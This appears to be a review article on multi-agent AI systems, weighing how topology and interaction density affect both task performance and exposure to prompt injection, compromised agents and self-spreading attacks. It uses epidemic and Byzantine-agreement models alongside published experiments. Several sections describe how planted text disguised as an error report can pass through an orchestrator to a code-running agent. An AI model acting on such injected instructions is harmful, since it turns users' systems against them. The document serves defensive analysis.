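# Security and performance in multi-agent AI systems: does more interaction between agents mean more exposure to attack?

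## How agents are connected, and what exposure means

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task by exchanging messages or sharing memory. An agent is a language model with standing instructions and usually some tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. Developers build these systems for programming, research and office work, where one job often needs several skills. The messages that let agents cooperate can also carry an attack. If one agent reads a web page that contains a malicious instruction and passes on what it read, the instruction may reach another agent that can carry it out. Researchers study when this happens, how much it depends on the way the agents are connected, and whether a designer can limit it without losing the performance gained by using several agents.

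*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of five agents built at Microsoft Research, which serves as a running example here. An orchestrator divides a task and hands the parts to the other four agents: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code, and one is a computer terminal that executes the code. Unlike the others, the terminal contains no language model, and it runs whatever it receives without any check on whether the code should be run.

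Suppose a user asks for a slide presentation on last month's papers in some field. The orchestrator writes a plan and sends the web reader to find and download the papers. The file reader extracts their contents, the coder writes a program that builds the slides, and the terminal runs the program and reports the output or an error. Before each new step, the orchestrator checks whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself, and whether it is making progress. It then decides which agent should act next and what that agent should do. These judgments depend heavily on what the other agents report, and some of those agents have just read material written by strangers.

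### Chain, star and mesh

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists, for each agent, the agents it may receive messages from and the agents it may send messages to, so links have a direction. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, compares six families of topology, but three cover most of what matters here.

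In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, so five agents have 4 links. In a star, a hub exchanges messages with every other agent, and the others don't message each other directly. Five agents have 8 links in a star, 4 into the hub and 4 out of it. The Microsoft team has roughly this shape, with the orchestrator as the hub. In a mesh, every agent can message every other agent, so five agents have 5 × 4 = 20 links.

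Interaction density is the share of all possible directed links that the system uses. Each of *n* agents could send messages to *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links. If the system uses *L* of them, its density is *L* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

| Layout | Links for *n* agents | Five agents: links | Five agents: density | Ten agents: links | Ten agents: density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
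| One-way chain | *n* − 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Two-way star | 2(*n* − 1) | 8 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Mesh | *n*(*n* − 1) | 20 | 1 | 90 | 1 |

A chain or star that doubles in size gains links but loses density, so whether it has "more interaction" depends on which measure is used. Networks with different shapes can also have the same density. If the five agents in the chain could reply to their neighbours, the chain would have 8 links and a density of 0.4, the same as the star, but a message between its two ends would need four steps, compared with at most two in the star. Some papers ignore the direction of links. The formula in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) counts each connected pair once. It gives the same density as the directed formula when every link runs both ways, but it would give the one-way chain a density of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

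The links a designer permits may also differ a lot from the links the agents use. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged the messages and file operations in 1,902 runs of AI coding teams. In their largest teams, sixteen agents that each owned one step of a processing chain, the average agent had 0.28 named-message partners out of a possible fifteen, a density of about 0.02. When the prompt named one agent as coordinator, no hub appeared. (The Microsoft team is different in this respect, because there the orchestrator actually selects which agent acts next.)

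Counting messages can also understate how connected agents are, because agents share files. One agent can write a file that seven others read without any messages being sent. For this reason, Destefanis and Aste treat files as points in the network, with their own incoming and outgoing links. Shared histories have a similar effect. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) examined frameworks in which each agent can see part of what the others have done, even in hub-and-spoke designs. Information in a hub-and-spoke team may therefore travel more as it would in a mesh.

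### Agents, links, messages and authority

Writers on this subject often conflate four quantities that can change independently: the number of agents, the number of links, the volume of messages, and the authority an attacker could reach through them.

Adding an agent does not always make a team more capable. Destefanis and Aste ran eight-agent teams on a programming task whose specification had only four parts, which left four agents with nothing to contribute. Those four sent 62% of the messages, because an agent that holds no information has to ask the others for everything.

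The volume of messages depends on both how many links the agents have and how long they talk. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) explains that a mesh sends *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round, so five agents send 60 over three rounds. If each agent may receive at most two messages a round, the total falls to at most 30. The figures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) show only a loose relationship between volume and structure. Centrally coordinated systems took 27.7 turns on average and decentralised ones 26.1, though a hub allows far fewer direct links than open conversation between peers. That paper also reports "message density", which measures how intensively agents communicate and differs from interaction density.

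The difference between links and volume matters for security. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models a false claim that spreads from agent to agent. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure to the claim, an agent with more links passes on more exposure in total, and the error spreads more easily at first. If each sender instead divides a fixed total among its recipients, adding links weakens each one, and when all agents are equally susceptible, density no longer affects whether the error starts to spread. Whether denser systems are riskier therefore depends on which assumption applies.

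Authority means what an agent can do to the world: run code, spend money, send email, use a password, or delegate any of these to another agent. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, stresses that the damage depends on what authority an attacker can reach, as well as which agents. Adding a proofreader with no tools to the Microsoft team gives the star two more links but no new dangerous power. Giving the web reader permission to run code adds no links, but text from a hostile page is then one decision away from being executed.

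Exposure is the set of ways an attacker's input can reach an agent that is able to cause harm. If an attacker has planted text on a web page, the routes to count are those from the web reader to the terminal that visit no agent twice. The star has one, through the orchestrator. The five-agent mesh has 16: one direct, three through one other agent, six through two and six through all three. A one-way chain has one route if the web reader comes before the terminal and none if it comes after, although its density is 0.2 either way.

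Agents along a route may drop the planted text, reword it until it is harmless, or refuse to act on it, so sixteen routes do not make an attack sixteen times as likely. However, He and colleagues observe that most existing frameworks let agents act on messages without verifying them, so any resistance has to come from the models themselves.

### Three attackers

How much the links matter depends on where the attacker starts.

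*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who make harmful requests as ordinary users and cannot alter the models or the system's code. The request usually goes to the orchestrator first, and the test is whether the agents refuse it. Topology matters indirectly, because an orchestrator may split the request into small steps that each look harmless to the agent receiving them.

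An outsider has no access to the system but controls something that one of its agents will read. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting text in a page, file or email so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the attacks of Triedman and colleagues, every agent is benign and the user is the victim. The planted text resembles a routine error report. The agent that reads it relays it to the orchestrator, which treats it as an honest report from one of its own agents, and the agent that runs code then does what the outsider wanted. This attacker depends mainly on the route from the agent that reads the text to the more powerful agent.

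The third attacker already has a compromised agent inside the system, one whose output the attacker controls or has corrupted. He et al. describe several ways this can happen. A developer may install an unverified model with hidden malicious behaviour, someone may tamper with an agent's standing instructions, or agents from different suppliers may join a shared system without proper checks. The compromised agent's position determines how many others it can message directly. In a five-agent star, a web reader can message one agent and the orchestrator can message four. In a five-agent mesh, any agent can message four.

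Yang and colleagues add an attacker who controls shared components such as the message router or the memory store. In the 44 evaluation works they audited, though, a compromised member agent is among the most common settings. Findings about one type of attacker do not automatically apply to another. For example, cutting direct links between specialist agents may contain a compromised specialist, but it does nothing to stop a harmful request that enters through the orchestrator.

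### Two success rates

Benign task success is the share of harmless tasks that a system completes. Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Both need to be measured on the same configuration, meaning the same models, roles, links, memory and tools, because a system can look safe only because it fails at most tasks, including the attacker's.

Hagag and colleagues found that their systems built on GPT-4o completed between 2.3% and 9.1% of harmful desktop tasks and between 0% and 2% of benign ones. The low attack figure is weak evidence that anything in the design resists misuse, because a team of agents that can hardly operate a desktop will rarely do harm with it.

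Their browser tests show the opposite problem, a difference that the attack figure hides. Two versions of a star in which the orchestrator hands its plan to one executing agent both completed 5% of the harmful tasks, against 10% for a single agent working alone. On benign tasks one version succeeded 92.9% of the time, as often as the single agent, and the other 83.3%. Judged by attacks alone they are equally good, although one had lost four of the 42 benign tasks. (With so few tasks, that gap could partly be chance.)

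Attack success rates from different studies should also be compared with care. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluation works compute one, and that the works count different events over different units, such as a run, a message or an agent. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, the single browser agent completed the harmful task in 10% of cases and took some harmful action without finishing in another 14%. Its attack success rate is 10% if only completed tasks count, and 24% if partial ones count too.

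### Three meanings of "bounded risk"

Risk is bounded when it stays under a stated limit, but authors attach the limit to quite different things.

The weakest sense is a low average risk score in a test. If 90 of 100 runs score 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other 10 score 1, the average is 0.28. That is under a limit of 0.3, even though one run in ten received the worst possible score. The average also describes only the attacks in that test, and an attacker who sees the defence can try a different attack.

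A designer can instead limit the team's estimated risk. Each agent gets a number for its expected risk, and the program that assembles the team may pick only combinations whose numbers add up to less than a ceiling. The program can obey this rule in every run, but whether the real risk stays low depends on the estimates being right and on the sum capturing what happens when the agents interact. If the web reader's number is too low, for example, the program can approve a team whose real risk is above the ceiling.

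The strongest sense is a limit that the system enforces regardless of what the agents output. A terminal without a network connection cannot send stolen files over the internet, however persuasive the instructions it receives. Yang and colleagues describe Maris, a system that places reference monitors on tool use and on messages between agents. These programs check each transfer against a fixed policy. The limit holds only if every relevant flow passes through a monitor and the policy forbids the right things. An attacker can still do any harm that the policy permits.

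### The claim in two steps

The claim examined here is that better-performing configurations interact more and are therefore more exposed to attack. *SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) is a recent example, stating that "higher-performing configurations can increase interaction density and exposure". The word "can" makes this cautious, and few people would deny that it sometimes happens. As a general rule, the claim requires both that better-performing configurations interact more and that more interaction increases exposure.

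One step in the argument is that configurations with higher benign task success use a larger share of their possible links. This is plausible where agents correct each other's mistakes or hold different pieces of the information, but it is far from guaranteed. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* reports that its method kept accuracy high across teams of different sizes while limiting how many messages each agent received.

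The other step is that more interaction means more exposure, because extra links give an attacker more ways to reach an agent that can do harm. The simplest argument for this is that the attacker has 16 routes in the mesh and only one in the star. But an extra link can also bring in an agent that spots the attack, and Yang and colleagues caution that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and what needs protecting. Extra links could even improve a team's work without adding exposure, if they connect only agents that have no dangerous tools and no path to an agent that has them.

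## What probability and graph models predict

Mathematical models show what follows from assumptions about how agents behave, but those assumptions still have to be tested. Four models bear on the claim that more interaction means more exposure, and their results conflict. The any-agent and majority models count how many agents must fail before harm follows, and leave out which agents talk to each other. Adding links makes matters worse in the epidemic model, where infection spreads through them, but helps in the theory of Byzantine agreement, where agents use them to check what someone said.

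### When one failure is enough

An aggregation rule turns several agents' proposals into one action. Under the any-agent rule, the system carries out an action as soon as a single agent proposes it. Suppose an attacker's text reaches all *n* agents, each has the same probability *p* of proposing the harmful action, and the agents fail independently. The system avoids the harmful action only if no agent proposes it, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.24, the risk is 0.56 for three agents, 0.75 for five and 0.85 for seven.

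This formula has no term for links between agents, so seven agents that never exchange a message have the same risk as a mesh of seven. The risk rises because each added agent has the authority to trigger the action alone. An agent without that authority doesn't count towards *n*. To keep seven agents at the risk of a single one, a designer would have to cut each agent's *p* from 0.24 to about 0.04.

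Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, report nearly the same numbers for a real product. OpenClaw is a multi-agent system that people run on their own machines, and its agents' outputs can directly trigger shell commands, browser actions and other tools. In 800 trials per configuration, the compromise rate was 0.24 for one agent, 0.57 for three, 0.75 for five and 0.86 for seven.

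Sampling error could easily have produced a worse fit. The 95% confidence interval for the single-agent rate runs from 0.21 to 0.27, which the formula converts to a range of 0.81 to 0.89 for seven agents. Live agents could also depart from the formula because some injected texts work better than others. If all seven agents read the same text, an effective one will tend to fool several of them and a weak one none, which brings the risk that at least one agent is fooled below 0.85.

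The evaluation method is the likely explanation. The procedure fixes a random seed, and a function named "SimulateAttack" applies predefined attacks to each point of entry. For multi-agent configurations, the procedure runs separately for each agent and then combines the results. The paper also names three language models and reports that their sampling settings were fixed, so live model calls may lie behind the single-agent rates, but it is unclear how much of the testing used them. Either way, if the agents run separately and a program combines their results, independence is largely built into the procedure. The 0.86 then confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about seven agents that talk to each other.

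Some of the paper's other figures conflict. Under injection, the three models have attack success rates of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.31, so a single agent built on any of them should have a failure rate above 0.24. The average with defences on is 0.23, much closer to 0.24. The abstract, however, gives the same three numbers as rates of successful mitigation.

A separate evaluation, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), found an overall attack success rate of 19.42% for OpenClaw and between 16.02% and 54.85% for five variants. The attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but these rates suggest that 0.24 is a plausible value for *p*. If they were single-agent probabilities, three agents under the any-agent rule would have a risk of 0.41 with the most resistant variant and 0.91 with the least resistant.

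Jamshidi and colleagues also tested defences, chiefly policy checks on powerful tools and filters before execution. Attack success fell by 0.10, benign task success fell from 0.93 to 0.89, and median latency rose from 420 to 468 milliseconds. With these defences, the paper's risk score fell by 0.15 for prompts that try to change an agent's role but rose by 0.01 for hidden instructions. The paper's figures for unintended gains in authority are again inconsistent, because it reports both a mean reduction of 0.02 and a fall from 0.21 to 0.09.

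Under the any-agent rule, reducing *p* by 0.10 for each agent also helps less than it seems to. If *p* falls from 0.24 to 0.14, seven agents still have a risk of 0.65. Two defended agents have a risk of 0.26, slightly more than one undefended agent.

### When a majority must fail together

Under a majority rule, the system acts only if more than half of the agents propose the same action, so an attacker facing seven agents must fool at least four. If each agent fails independently with probability *p* = 0.24, the probability that at least four fail is about 0.06, so adding agents lowers the risk under this rule.

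| Agents | Any-agent, independent | Any-agent, reported for OpenClaw | Majority, independent | Majority, highest possible | Majority, reported for OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The OpenClaw figures for the majority rule rise with the number of agents, but the figure for seven agents can't be right if *p* is 0.24. Seven agents that each fail with probability 0.24 produce an average of 1.68 failures per attack. A majority failure requires at least four agents to fail, so it can occur in at most 1.68/4 = 0.42 of attacks, however correlated the agents are. Agents might fail more often in a group because they influence each other, but then the match between the any-agent figures and the independence formula would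 be a coincidence. The paper also lists as a limitation that its analysis covered only the permissive rule. These figures are therefore weak evidence that risk grows with team size under a majority vote.

Correlation is a more serious problem for voting. If all seven agents run on the same model and read the same text, they may all fall for an attack or all resist it. With perfect correlation, a majority fails whenever one agent would, so the risk returns to 0.24. The any-agent risk also becomes 0.24, because seven identical agents give the attacker no extra chances. Correlation therefore lowers the risk under the any-agent rule and raises it under the majority rule. Suppose half of all attacks fool either everyone or no one, and agents fail independently on the other half. Seven agents then have a risk of 0.55 under the any-agent rule and 0.15 under the majority rule.

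Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, especially when both models were accurate overall. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of such questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and found that their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

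These figures measure ordinary mistakes, so they can't be used directly in a model of attacks. An attacker may fool several models at once less often than the figures suggest, if a trick tuned to one model fails on the others, or more often, by searching for text that fools all of them. But a designer who buys three different models has little support for assuming that they fail independently.

Voting also needs several agents that can judge the same proposal. In the Microsoft team, only the coder writes programs and only the web reader sees the page, so no majority can form unless the designer adds agents that repeat their work.

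### Spread along links

The epidemic model puts the network back in. Each agent is either clean or infected, meaning that it passes the attacker's text on. An infected agent infects a clean one that it can message at rate *β*, and infected agents recover at rate *δ*, after which they can catch the infection again. Write *x*ᵢ for the probability that agent *i* is infected, and let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if agent *j* can send messages to agent *i* and 0 otherwise. Treating the agents' states as independent gives

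rate of change of xᵢ = β(1 − xᵢ) · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ − δxᵢ

Early in an attack nearly every agent is clean, so 1 − *x*ᵢ is close to 1. The equations for all the agents then combine into one, in which the rate of change of *x* is (*βA* − *δI*)*x*, where *I* is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of *A* is a pattern of infection that the matrix merely rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue, *λ*₁, outgrows the rest, and it changes at the rate *βλ*₁ − *δ*. Infection therefore grows when

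β/δ > 1/λ₁

and dies out when the ratio is smaller. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025), a mathematical survey that derives the same threshold, credits it to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti, Wang and Faloutsos.

*λ*₁ is easy to calculate for simple layouts. In a mesh of ten equally infected agents, each agent receives messages from nine others, so *λ*₁ = 9. In a ring, each agent exchanges messages with two neighbours, so *λ*₁ = 2. In a star of ten, the hub and the outer agents have different infection levels, *h* and *l*. The hub receives messages from nine outer agents, and each outer agent receives messages only from the hub, so *λh* = 9*l* and *λl* = *h*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *λ*² = 9, so *λ*₁ = 3.

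| Ten agents | Density | *λ*₁ | Spread persists if *β*/*δ* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-way ring | 0.22 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Two-way star | 0.20 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Mesh | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |

The star has a lower density than the ring but also a lower threshold, because its hub keeps reinfecting the other agents. The effect of adding agents also depends on the layout. Doubling the team to twenty raises *λ*₁ to 19 in a mesh and to about 4.4 in a star, even though the star's density halves, while *λ*₁ stays at 2 in a ring. Neither team size nor interaction density can therefore substitute for *λ*₁.

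On undirected networks, the result also holds for many other models. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) argues that in every spread model published by then, topology affects the threshold only through *λ*₁, alongside a constant that depends on the model. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the same condition to specify when false claims among language models fade over successive rounds.

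Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a large outbreak. If agents become immune after recovering, an infection on a ring can only spread left and right until each front fails to pass it on. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that the expected outbreak then stays small however large the ring is, even above the threshold set by *λ*₁. Small teams also show no sharp change at the threshold. Niu and colleagues simulated 32-node networks and counted an outbreak when a false claim infected at least seven nodes. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with the spread factor at 0.64, below the critical value of 1, and in 19.6% with it at 1.20.

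Persistence may be the wrong thing to measure for a single prompt injection. A one-way chain has *λ*₁ = 0 because no message comes back, so no infection can sustain itself. But text planted at the start of the chain can still reach the terminal at the end and run there once, which is enough for many attackers. The threshold matters more for self-copying attacks and for false claims that agents repeat to each other.

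Whether an infection dies out also depends on how agents recover. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a self-spreading attack in which agents recover when operators find and clean them. In its projection, each agent has five peers and an attack succeeds 40% of the time. If operators clean 5% of the infected agents per cycle, the infection settles at about 95% of the population. The same formula gives about 37% if they clean half. If nobody clears the agents' memory, the recovery rate *δ* is zero, and any infection that can spread is above the threshold in a ring or a mesh. The layout then affects how fast the infection spreads, but cutting links won't make it die out unless the cuts isolate part of the team.

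### Agreement despite traitors

Decades before language models, computer scientists began to study the opposite problem, in which several processors exchange messages and must settle on one value although some of them may send false messages. A faulty processor can send a wrong value, and it can also send different values to different processors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease called this the Byzantine Generals Problem, and such faulty processors are now called Byzantine. Agreement means that all honest (non-faulty) processors settle on the same value and that, if the sender is honest, they settle on the value it sent.

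Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors can't reliably agree if even one of them lies, and that tolerating *f* liars requires 3*f* + 1 processors. With digital signatures, which stop a liar from altering what others have said, 2*f* + 1 are enough. Their result assumes that every processor can message every other one.

Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, extended the result to incomplete networks. Agreement without signatures is possible if and only if the faulty members number less than a third of the total and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. With *n* members and *f* traitors, the conditions are

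n ≥ 3f + 1 and connectivity ≥ 2f + 1

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains why that much connectivity is enough. A sender can pass copies of its message along 2*f* + 1 routes that share no intermediate member. Each traitor is on at most one route, so at most *f* copies arrive corrupted and at least *f* + 1 arrive intact, and the receiver can recover the message by taking the majority.

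Seven agents can tolerate two traitors if they are well enough connected. Removing two agents that aren't neighbours splits a ring of seven, so the ring has a connectivity of 2 and tolerates no traitors. A star also tolerates none, since all messages pass through the hub. A mesh of seven has a connectivity of 6 by convention and tolerates two. To tolerate even one traitor, each agent needs at least three partners, which takes at least 11 of the 21 possible two-way connections, a density of 0.52. Tolerating two takes at least 18, a density of 0.86.

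*Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Incomplete Networks* (2020) proves that Dolev's limits still hold when messages can arrive after any delay, provided that members can make random choices. *Improved Connectivity Condition for Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015) gives a procedure that works whenever fewer than a third of the members are faulty and no minimal set of members whose removal would split the network has a faulty majority. A network can therefore tolerate more faulty members than Dolev's worst case allows if they aren't concentrated at a bottleneck.

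LeBlanc and colleagues extended the idea in 2013 to resilient consensus, in which members repeatedly average their neighbours' values and each ignores the most extreme ones it receives. The network condition is *r*-robustness, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that limiting the influence of more traitors requires a denser network.

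### Why links harm in one model and protect in the other

In the epidemic model, one message from an infected agent can be enough to infect the receiver, so each extra incoming link adds risk. Extra routes help in Byzantine agreement, because the receiver waits for several copies of a message and accepts the majority version, which makes a false copy easier to outvote. These are the any-agent and majority rules applied to incoming messages. If seven messages are each corrupted independently with probability 0.24, a receiver that any single corrupted message can mislead goes wrong with probability 0.85, while one that follows the majority goes wrong with probability 0.06.

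Lee and colleagues tested something close to this contrast. Seven agents in a full mesh answered 30 common-sense questions. One agent was hostile, and two of the honest ones ran on a weaker model. In one version, agents trusted the confidence each sender claimed. The hostile agent claimed complete certainty, and average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. In the other version, each agent scored the answers it received, dropped up to three that it rated below its own, and reconsidered. Accuracy stayed at 69.5%. Both versions used the same links. The test was small and had only one hostile agent, and the filter depends on the agents' scoring, so a wrong answer that looks right will pass.

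The copies an agent compares also have to be independent, and adding links between agents doesn't make them so. Suppose the web reader in a mesh honestly passes a poisoned page to every other agent, and each of them forwards it to the rest. Every agent then holds several matching copies of the same poisoned text. Byzantine agreement ensures that honest agents agree on what the sender said, but not that it is true or safe to act on. When an outsider has planted the text, comparing messages helps only if another agent has separate evidence, such as a different source for the same fact or the user's original request.

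Niu and colleagues put both effects into one model. In their example, 32 agents each start with an independent opinion that is right with probability 0.65, and each takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours. Each agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. Each link also carries a fixed exposure to a false claim. If an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability 1/6, every layout is below the epidemic threshold. If the probability is 1/3, agents with equal numbers of neighbours must have fewer than 25 each to stay below the threshold, so network densities of about 0.52 to 0.77 meet both requirements. If it is 2/3, no network is both accurate enough and below the threshold.

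The inputs are illustrative, and the range depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the agents' opinions were perfectly correlated, accuracy would stay at 0.65 however many neighbours voted, and no density would meet the target. If senders instead divide a fixed total of exposure, the upper limit disappears. So more interaction can improve performance and increase exposure in the same system, but only under particular assumptions about how agents send and read messages.

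### Where language-model agents depart from the models

Agreement theory assumes that honest members follow the procedure. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. No agent had a stake in the outcome, every agent could message every other, and there were no traitors. Of 600 runs, 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. The study tested two small models, and the larger succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller, so stronger models may agree much more reliably. Warning the larger model that traitors might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

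When Berdoz and colleagues added malicious agents, groups mostly ran out of time and seldom agreed on a corrupted value. Stalling is the better way to fail for a system that must not run hostile code, but it lowers the success rate on benign tasks and gives an attacker an easy way to stop the work.

The number of traitors may also grow during a task, because a compromised agent can compromise others. Dolev's conditions assume an upper limit on that number. A mesh of seven agents that tolerates two traitors loses its guarantee when a third agent is compromised, and the links that provided the guarantee may have spread the attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes this point and adds that classical guarantees don't apply to language models, because the theory assumes deterministic, verifiable agents. Randomness alone doesn't rule out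 such guarantees, since randomised procedures for agreement exist. The difficulty is that an honest language model may depart from the procedure, and other agents can't easily tell its mistake from an attack.

The simple epidemic model gives every agent the same rates, but measured spread appears much less even. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents. If spread is this uneven, an average rate would understate the danger from a few agents and overstate it for the rest, and removing one well-placed agent could reduce spread more than removing some links across the whole network.

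Language-model agents can also judge a message's content, which neither the epidemic model nor Dolev's conditions take into account. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found them more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional agents, and reports good results from a confidence-weighted vote even when 85.7% of the agents were faulty. That is far beyond Dolev's limit of one third, but it is possible if an agent can check an answer for itself instead of counting copies. The vote that collapsed in the test by Lee and colleagues was also weighted by confidence, so the result depends on faulty agents not lying about their confidence. Extra links do less harm than the epidemic model predicts if an agent that rejects a planted instruction once will reject it again from five other senders, but more if repetition persuades the agent.

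## Experiments that change the links between agents

Experiments can test these predictions by keeping the agents the same and changing only which of them can exchange messages. Some measure how well each layout performs. Others put one hostile agent into the team and measure how many wrong answers it spreads or how much private data it extracts. Most of the teams below had between three and six agents. Several of the tests used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so their exact rates are out of date. The comparisons between layouts may stay valid longer because they depend partly on how messages travel, but newer models could change those too.

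### Links carry mistakes and corrections

An extra link can carry a mistake or a correction. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles worked as a team to answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The researchers collected 500 questions the team had answered correctly and 500 it had got wrong. On the first set, they made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. On the second, they gave one agent the right answer and checked whether the team's answer became right. They repeated both tests on layouts ranging from a chain to a team with every permitted link.

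In this set-up, an agent can receive input only from agents that acted before it, so six agents can have at most 15 links, a density of 0.5. The chain has 5 links, a density of 0.17.

To score a layout on one question, let *F*ᵢ be 1 if changing agent *i*'s output changes whether the team is right, and 0 otherwise. Let *d*ᵢ be the number of links that agent *i* has. The score for *N* agents is

(1/N) · Σᵢ Fᵢ/√dᵢ

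With planted mistakes, the fullest layout scored highest and the chain scored up to 19% lower. With planted right answers, the chain scored lowest and the fullest layout scored 10.5% higher. These gaps look small partly because the square root lowers the scores of agents with many links, and every agent in the fullest layout has five. If all agents are equally likely to change the result, the scores imply that one agent's mistake makes the team's answer wrong about 2.2 times as often in the fullest layout as in the chain, and that one agent's right answer corrects the team's about twice as often. Extra links would then increase both effects by nearly the same factor, so whether they help would depend on whether the agents have more mistakes or more right answers to pass on.

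Accuracy peaked at what Shen and colleagues call moderate sparsity, somewhere between the chain and the fullest layout. The densest design also scored lower than sparser ones in their later tests with GPT-4o, where teams of four to six agents worked through six benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A single agent averaged 80.8%, a chain 84.5%, a random graph 85.3% and a fully connected team 82.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fully connected team scored 80.1%, below both the chain (88.3%) and the single agent (82.3%).

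### Performance does not rise steadily with density

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first published in December 2025, is a much larger comparison. It covers 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tested each configuration on 20 to 100 tasks from one of six benchmarks, and the main comparison used at most four agents. In one design, the agents never message each other, and a final step joins their outputs. The others are a star, a mesh and a hybrid that adds some direct links between the outer agents of a star.

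The table gives each design's change in success relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Unlinked agents | Star | Mesh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
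| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time. Unlinked agents did slightly better (+1.7%) and the star did much worse (−19.2%).

Linking agents that previously worked alone helped on all five benchmarks in the table, but adding more links after that had no consistent effect. The mesh did better than the star on three benchmarks and worse on two. The hybrid, which adds direct links to a star, had a smaller gain than the star in finance (73.1% versus 80.8%) but also a smaller loss in planning (39.1% versus 50.3%).

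The kind of task explains much of the difference. In the finance tasks, one agent could search company filings while another read the news and a third assessed how a merger would affect operations. A typical planning task involved finding a recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object, and these steps depended on each other. The star still assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the crafting agent could see both itself.

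Teams that exchanged more messages also had fewer tokens left for working on the problem, because every configuration had the same average budget of about 4,800 tokens per trial. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a curve fitted to the results predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven, while the mesh built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best with fewer. Teams with the same links might perform better if the user paid for a larger budget.

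The paper also fits a curve in which success rises with the number of messages per turn and then levels off. This is weak evidence that communication causes success. Only three of the designs exchange messages, and the analysis gives each a single value for message density. The curve predicts 33% success for the hybrid, but the reported figure is 45.2%. In a regression on all 260 configurations, message density had no detectable effect (p = 0.585).

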